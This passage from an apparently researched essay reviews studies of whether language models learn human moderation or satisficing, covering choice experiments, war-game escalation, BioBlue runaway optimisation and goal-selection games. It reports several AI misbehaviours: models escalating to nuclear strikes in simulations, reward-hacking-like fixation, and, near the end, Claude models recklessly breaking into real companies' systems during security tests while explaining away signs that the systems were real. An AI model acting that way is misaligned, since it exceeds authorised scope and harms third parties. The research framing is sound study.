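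On preference questions, the newer and larger models were more likely to share such inconsistencies. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one of the six questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On belief questions, the newer and larger models were more often correct. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten questions correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Gemini 1.5 Pro also gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions, so one model can combine human-like preferences with rational beliefs.

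The results for preferences seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who found that more capable models kept closer to expected value. The difference may come from the questions. Kahneman and Tversky's problems appear in many books and articles, usually with the answer most people give, so a model could have learned that answer as a fact about people. The thousands of gambles in Liu and colleagues' study have not been written about in this way, so a model had to work out each one.

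Bini and colleagues defined a human-like answer narrowly, as an irrational answer that matched the most common human response. If 70 percent of people make a mistake and a model makes it every time, all of the model's answers count as human-like, even though they don't vary as people's answers do.

The researchers also gave models with image input two tasks closer to finance. When forecasting a series of numbers, smaller models overestimated how long a trend would last, as people do, and larger models made this mistake less. But when investing in stocks, larger models were more influenced by the visually striking parts of a price chart, as people are. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power make their beliefs more accurate. They didn't test either idea, and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

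### Sharing money and accepting jobs

Models can also show a human tendency more strongly than people do. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a working paper from the US Federal Reserve, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) asked open post-trained models to divide a sum of money with another player. If the other player refused the offer, the model kept everything, so a purely selfish player would offer nothing. Most models offered close to half, though Google's Gemma 3 offered nothing.

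To measure this, the researchers assumed that a player who gives away a share p of the pot, up to half, values the result as

$$v(p)=(1-p)-\alpha(1-2p),$$

where α is the dislike of ending up with more than the other player. Giving away one more dollar costs a dollar but narrows the gap by two. An even split is therefore best if α is above 0.5, and giving nothing is best if it is below. Estimates of aversion to inequality from human experiments average a little under 0.5. For eight of the nine models with an estimate, α was between about 1.5 and 3.7.

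This looks like a strong form of moderation, but it weakened in most models when Cook and colleagues rewrote the game as a currency trade with the same payoffs. Those models moved toward keeping everything, and the two Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. In the original version, models often referred to research on such games. Microsoft's Phi 4 justified offering 40 percent partly by saying that offers of 40 to 50 percent "are commonly accepted". Phi 4 was misapplying what scholars have written about people, because that finding comes from a different game, in which a refusal leaves both players with nothing.

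A second test comes closer to satisficing. Each model played an unemployed worker who received a daily benefit and one job offer a day. Accepting an offer meant earning that wage for life, and each day carried a small chance of death. The instructions were to maximize lifetime income. The larger models mostly behaved as if they had a threshold, rejecting wages below it and accepting wages above it.

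A maximizer would have a threshold here too, as in the earlier search examples, so the useful evidence is how the threshold moved. It rose when typical wages were higher, which fits both a maximizer and Simon's adjustable aspiration level. A maximizer's threshold should also fall when death is more likely, because waiting is then worth less. Cook and colleagues' figures show no clear effect of the risk of death in seven of the eight models, and in the eighth the threshold rose. The thresholds of the students in Caplin and colleagues' study likewise didn't fall when a maximizer's should have.

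That is some evidence that the models used a rule of thumb, though they may just have failed to account for the risk. Their thresholds were also low. To explain such low thresholds as maximizing, the researchers had to assume that a dollar tomorrow was worth between 20 and 80 cents today, which implies much less patience than people usually show. Cook and colleagues suspect that post-training makes models impatient by rewarding quick, direct answers. If they are right, a model can settle early for reasons that have little to do with the people whose writing it was trained on.

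### Training on the choices themselves

If ordinary text leaves out how people choose, training a model on a direct record of choices should improve its predictions of what they choose. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The training loss covered only the participants' responses, so the model learned to predict what people did and not the wording of the instructions.

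They then tested Centaur on people whose transcripts it had not seen. Its average penalty per response, calculated with the same logarithm as in ordinary text prediction, was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for untuned Llama. That is equivalent to raising the probability assigned to a person's actual response from 56 to 64 percent. Centaur also did better on several kinds of experiment missing from its training data. One of these used three slot machines, while the versions in the training data had two or more than three. In that experiment, the penalty fell from 0.62 to 0.42.

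Centaur also made its own choices in a game where players choose between a familiar option and a less familiar one. It earned about as much as people did and explored the less familiar option to a similar degree. Binz and colleagues note that many language models don't explore like this. Ordinary text may therefore be a poor source for learning how people explore, which is closely related to how they decide whether to keep searching.

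However, Llama's original training probably included few transcripts in this format, so some of the gain may come from learning how the experiments work, and it isn't a clean measure of what text leaves out. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on the same transcripts. When they replaced the details of what participants saw and the feedback they received with generic text, the models lost 75.7 percent of what they had learned. The models were therefore using the content of the tasks, not just the format or each person's previous choices.

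Two of Oh and Gobet's other results suggest that ordinary text contains more information about people's choices than Centaur's gain implies. The improvement from extra training shrank as models grew, from 0.203 in a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights to 0.138 in one with 14 billion, because the larger model already predicted people better before that training. On 18 new experiments, only three of the 14 tuned models beat the untuned 14-billion-weight model. Some of the other 11 could process only part of each transcript, but a larger model trained on ordinary text often predicted unfamiliar choices better than a smaller one tuned on millions of real choices.

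Centaur is also less reliable as a stand-in for a person than the accuracy of its predictions suggests. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur made substantially more errors than people on a card-sorting task in which the rule changes without warning, and that it more often stuck with the old rule. Predicting a person's next move from their real earlier moves is easier than producing a whole session without them.

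For some kinds of behavior, ordinary text is enough to make a post-trained model more human-like. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) reports that further training Qwen and Llama models on people's replies from online forums substantially reduced the measured differences from human responses. Those differences can't have arisen because web text lacked the behavior, since training on more web text reduced them. Post-training is a more likely cause. Centaur is stronger evidence of a gap in the record for choices that people seldom write down, but laboratory games are also a selective record, with low stakes, a fixed end and little about how people make choices such as which flat to live in.

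### War games and the literature on escalation

Reporting bias may be especially strong for international crises. Historians have written many books about the Cuban Missile Crisis but much less about disputes that diplomats settled quietly.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models in simulations of eight countries, all run by the same model. Each day, the countries chose actions from a list that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. All five models showed some escalation, often sudden, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. Rivera and colleagues hypothesized that models may have learned a bias toward escalation because scholars of international relations mostly study how nations escalate and have written less about how they calm down. They left this hypothesis for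 others to test.

The most violent of the five models was the base version of GPT-4, the only one without the usual post-training. This slightly supports the idea that the tendency came from text and that post-training restrained it. But base models are poor at following the rules of a simulation, and this one sometimes gave nonsensical reasons for its actions. In one case it reproduced the opening text of *Star Wars*, so the tendency may come from fiction as well as scholarship.

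These simulations had no human players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts, who worked in teams on an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. Post-trained models given the same crisis broadly agreed with the experts, but they could be more aggressive, and their choices depended on the model and the instructions. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

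The comparison is useful, but national security experts have read much of the scholarship that the models were trained on. If that scholarship encourages escalation, it may have influenced both groups, in which case the difference between them would understate its effect. The experts were also playing a game, and people may take risks in a game that they would avoid in a real crisis.

Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, ran newer post-trained models against one another in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated nuclear crises, and 95 percent of the games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons. No model surrendered or fully gave way, though models sometimes reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive in games with a deadline.

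Refusing to give way is a failure to settle, but it doesn't show unlimited ambition, because a player can escalate to defend one disputed province. The amount of writing about escalation also doesn't easily explain the effect of the deadline, because it was the same in both kinds of game. A model may have learned from that writing when brinkmanship succeeds, or worked this out from the rules. Payne's games had no human players either, so they don't show how much the models' choices differed from those people would have made.

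Researchers could test Rivera and colleagues' explanation with Tice and colleagues' method. They would remove the literature on crises from one model's training text, add accounts of compromise to another's, and have both models play the same games.

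## Whether models stop when they have enough

A test of whether a model stops has to let it keep acting after it has reached a sensible level, which a choice between two gambles does not do. In *BioBlue* (2025, revised February 2026), Pihlakas and Kuriakose built four small simulations that allow this.

### Four tasks in which more can be worse

Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two post-trained models from 2024, were each tested ten times on a task. Each run lasted 100 steps. At each step, the model read a few numbers about its situation, replied with an amount to take, and received a reward.

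In the first task, the model harvests potatoes from a stock that regrows faster when more is left in the ground. In the second, it eats to keep one bodily level near a target while random changes raise or lower the level. The third task has two independent levels of this kind. In the fourth, the model allocates at most ten units per step between two goals, and each additional unit collected for a goal adds less reward than the one before.

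The model loses no reward while a bodily level stays within a narrow band around its target of 100, but outside the band it loses more the further the level is from the target, in either direction. In one two-level run, GPT-4o mini had already pushed the second level to 301 above its target. It then took 15 more, a random change subtracted 7, and the level ended up 309 above. If the model had taken nothing, the level would have fallen to 294 above and the reward would have been better. It took 20 at the next step, and then 25. By the 99th step it was taking 325 at a time, and the level finished 10,978 above its target. In the steps that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print from this run, the first level was never more than 10 points from its target.

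Both models did well when controlling a single level. When controlling two, they sometimes drove one level far past its target, usually after a period of good control. In the fourth task, both models tended to put everything into one goal and abandon the other. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this from the eleventh step of one run until the end, when it had 1,076 units for one goal and 154 for the other. If the reward were the logarithm of each total (the paper's own curve may differ), adding ten more units to the neglected goal would then have increased the reward almost seven times as much as adding them to the other. Telling the models explicitly that balancing the goals earns more reward helped, but some runs still failed.

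The models made milder errors in the potato harvest. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and slowed the regrowth, but didn't wipe out the stock. GPT-4o mini let the stock grow to its maximum and then took too little, cycling between 2, 3 and 4 potatoes.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no failure rates, but they write that some runs succeeded to the end and that in many the model behaved sensibly for tens of steps before going wrong. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a plainer account of the same work, add that a model which had gone wrong usually didn't recover. They say they published selected runs instead of averages because runs fail at different steps and on different goals, so an average would hide the pattern. That is a good reason not to average the levels, but they could still have counted the failed runs. The count may be high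 for GPT-4o mini with two levels, since one printed example comes from the ninth sheet of a file that should contain only runs with failures, though these include mild ones such as needless repetition.

### Appetite or habit

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that models may fall back on maximizing without limit when they are uncertain, as programs trained by reinforcement learning tend to do. They also suspect that post-training is a cause when it simply adds several rewards together, because a model can then score well by pursuing only one goal and may never learn to balance them.

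The models' choices don't look much like attempts to get as much as possible. The two-level simulation had unlimited food, so a model maximizing its food could have asked for a million units at the first step. GPT-4o mini went up by fives. In the fourth task, splitting the harvest 10 and 0 yields no more in total than splitting it 5 and 5, so trying to get more units doesn't explain a lopsided split. In one run, GPT-4o mini seemed to be counting until it ran out of numbers. It began with 5 and 5, shifted one unit at a time until it reached 0 and 10, and then repeated that split to the end.

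A text predictor might well do this, because continuing a pattern is often the best prediction. Pihlakas and Kuriakose call it self-imitation, meaning that the model bases its next action on its own recent actions and less and less on the instructions. The rules of the simulation would make such a habit look like greed. A model couldn't take a negative amount, so copying any large enough number raised a level, and no number could lower it. A model stuck on zero would seem to neglect a level, and that also happened in some runs.

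A reworded abstract for *BioBlue* favors self-imitation as the explanation, but leaves open why models fail only when they have two goals. A model that copies itself should also fail with one goal. The same objection applies equally to the idea that models have a general disposition to maximize.

Weak control over long runs is a third explanation, and it is hard to separate from the second. Forgetting is unlikely, because the model saw the current levels at every step and its context (the text it can take in at once) was far from full. Since the task required no memory of earlier steps, researchers could rerun it and show the model only the current levels. If the drift disappeared, copying would be the likely cause, and if it remained, a disposition to maximize would become more plausible.

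Nobody seems to have published a repeat of *BioBlue* on newer models or on base models. Studies of other long tasks suggest that poor control lasted into 2026 in many models but not in the best ones. In *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), 12 models ran a simulated startup for a year, and only three consistently finished with more than their starting $200,000. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged $1.27 million. *BixBench3* (2026), a test of agents on long biology projects, found that the worst attempts were about twice as likely as attempts in general to end too soon or get stuck retrying the same thing. Among the 65 best attempts, one ended too soon and none got stuck. If *BioBlue*'s runaway levels have the same cause as those retry loops, a current model would probably do much better on that test.

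A model could get a perfect result in *BioBlue* without satisficing. The prompts told the models to "optimise for the best rewards", and the reward is highest near the target, so a flawless maximizer would also keep the level near 100. The tasks do test whether a model notices that it has too much, which matters for moderation.

### Settling too early

Other models have the opposite fault. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models rows of buttons with unknown, noisy payoffs. A model had 50 presses and was told to maximize its total payoff. To do well, it had to use some presses on buttons it hadn't tried, because one of them might be better than any it had found.

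The models tried too few buttons. With 10 buttons, the smallest model (2 billion weights) tried 40 percent of them on average, and the two larger ones (9 and 27 billion) tried 65 percent. When the models answered without reasoning first, all three tried about 25 percent. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45 percent. They mostly stopped exploring after about ten presses and kept pressing the best button they had found.

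Simon's satisficer stops searching because an option has reached her threshold. These models also took something decent and stopped looking, but they had no threshold. Suppose four of five buttons have given rewards of 0.3, 0.1, −0.5 and 0.5, and the fifth is untried. A satisficer who needs 1 tries the fifth button, while one who needs 0.4 stays with the button that gave 0.5. A greedy chooser stays with that button whatever the threshold, because it only compares the options it has tried. If every reward were 10 lower, it would still choose that button and lose 9.5 per press. By contrast, the satisficing rule that Shinriki and colleagues modeled stops exploring only once an option meets the target.

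A greedy chooser also keeps collecting rewards after it stops exploring, pressing its favorite button for the rest of the game. An agent with this fault could settle on the first plan that worked and pursue it without limit. It would be less effective than a good maximizer, which might make people safer, but its goal would be just as ambitious.

The largest model stopped exploring even when it could work out what to do. Schmied and colleagues had it calculate which button a standard exploration method would choose next. It identified the right button 87 percent of the time, but even then it usually pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. When a program forced it to try every button once at the start, it came close to the best achievable score.

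Models also copied earlier actions in these tests. When Schmied and colleagues filled the history with repeated presses of one button, the smallest model pressed that button again up to 96 percent of the time, however low the reward. The largest did so 14 percent of the time. They suspect that this habit comes from learning to predict text. If so, training on text does affect when models stop, but the effect is unrelated to how the writers of that text made choices. The results also suggest that a larger model might avoid the drift in *BioBlue*, though the largest Gemma model was greedy instead.

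After 30,000 rounds of reinforcement learning on the game's rewards, the smallest model tried 12 percentage points more of the buttons before stopping. A bonus for each untried button raised the share tried from about 50 to 70 percent. Developers can apparently make an agent search longer with a small change to the reward, and a penalty for needless searching might make it stop sooner.

These models were small and are now old, and not all models settle early. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes models that choose well but learn differently from people.

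### Goals that people and models choose for themselves

In all these tasks the researchers supplied the goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) lets the player choose it. The player is an apprentice alchemist who can brew six potions, each with a fixed secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a certain order. After some practice, the player has 144 turns, and on each turn picks a potion, tries a recipe and sees whether it worked. A surprise test on all six potions follows. The 175 human players earned no money for learning recipes.

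Five models played a text version 50 times each. One was Centaur, which Binz and colleagues trained on psychology experiments. The table gives averages. The first column converts entropy, a measure of spread, into the number of potions that would give the same entropy if a player used each equally often.

| Player | Potions pursued, out of 6 | Chose the same potion again | Correct while learning | Correct on the test |
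|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.3 | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.5 | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| Centaur | 4.1 | 35% | 26% | 17% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.2 | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.1 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.1 | 93% | 7% | 16% |

People worked through nearly all the potions, though they didn't have to. GPT-5 typically found one recipe that worked and brewed that potion for the rest of the game. Molinaro and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, since the model collected successes without learning much. GPT-5 could equally have been satisficing, if one working recipe was enough for it, or maximizing, if its goal was to fill as many flasks as possible. The game doesn't define what counts as enough, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

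Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeated itself just as often and almost always failed. A player can keep trying a potion that never works, so a high rate of repetition doesn't show that the player has settled for a good result. The model did much better when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves that had the same structure, but it still kept to about one goal.

Asking GPT-5 to reason first made it succeed almost every time while learning and left it fixed on one potion. Telling it to act like a human participant barely changed its choices. The newer GPT-5.4, which played the original game through a web browser, also returned to the same potion 84 percent of the time, often with a recipe that had already failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people on most measures, but its runs varied less than people did.

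In a second game, players fill fishing nets with one kind of animal at a time. Switching to another kind discards the catch so far, but sometimes the offers change so much that switching is worth it. People stay with one kind too long. Molinaro and colleagues measured how large the advantage of switching had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay. An ideal player would score 0. People averaged 3.17, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.49, Qwen3 32B 2.67 and GPT-5 4.55. Centaur scored −1.68, so it switched too readily, and it filled about half as many nets as people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned the animal it had started with in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each.

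The human-like scores don't establish that the models learned stubbornness from human text. Qwen3 32B also chose worse than people when it did switch, so its score may reflect poor play in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have trained on the original human study's data, which is public. Holding on to a goal too long also differs from wanting too much, since a player who refuses to switch from crabs to octopuses still finishes with a net at a fixed size.

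A model that persists at a task becomes dangerous when it overrides norms to do so. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. It judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no goals beyond those tasks. Reward training may be as good an explanation for this recklessness as human-written text. However, the models also explained away evidence that the systems were real, and Anthropic found no single cause for this habit, which did not grow during reinforcement learning.

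### The missing experiment

None of these studies gave a plain base model a stated threshold and then an easy way to keep searching. The base model matters because Binz and colleagues found that post-training makes models less like people, so testing a finished assistant can't show what a model learns from text alone. Without a stated threshold, nobody can tell a satisficer from a greedy chooser. Continuing has to be easy because a maximizer also stops when searching further is hard.

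Researchers could test this with the flat hunt described earlier, presented as a renter's diary for the model to continue. The renter needs a flat that scores at least 70, she can return to any flat she has seen, and each viewing costs her a little. The researchers would fill in the scores, and the model would write whether she signs or views another.

Suppose every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely and she has just seen a 72. One more viewing would improve on that by

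$$\frac{(100-72)^2}{200}=3.92$$

points on average. If a viewing costs her the equivalent of 0.02 points, a maximizer should continue until she has found a 98. A satisficer signs for the 72. The researchers would then change one thing at a time.

| Situation | Satisficer | Greedy chooser | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best flat so far scores 60 | keeps looking | may sign | keeps looking |
| Best flat scores 72, next viewing nearly free | signs | may sign | keeps looking |
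| Same flat, but she now needs 80 | keeps looking | may sign | keeps looking |
| Same flat, she needs 70, next viewing costs 10 points | signs | may sign | signs |

Only the satisficer's choice depends on the threshold. To detect a model that is copying its own earlier text, the researchers could replace the diary's earlier entries with a one-line summary in half the runs. They should also sample at a temperature of 1, since a lower temperature can itself lengthen a search.

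People would do the same search with the same scores and costs. Suppose 80 percent of them sign for the flat that scores 72, but the renter signs for it in only 50 percent of the diaries the base model writes. Some of people's moderation would then not have carried over to the model. Similar rates would suggest that it had, at least for flats. Testing the post-trained version of the same model would show how much moderation later training adds or removes.

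A stated threshold makes the task easier than choosing a flat in real life, because a model can just apply the number. Some runs should therefore leave the threshold out and give only the renter's needs, such as a quiet bedroom and a short walk to work. The researchers would ask the human participants beforehand which flats they would accept, so that there would still be a standard for comparison.

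A diary also only describes a search. A second version of the test should use a log of commands from a program that books flats, because the next command the model writes would either end the search or continue it.
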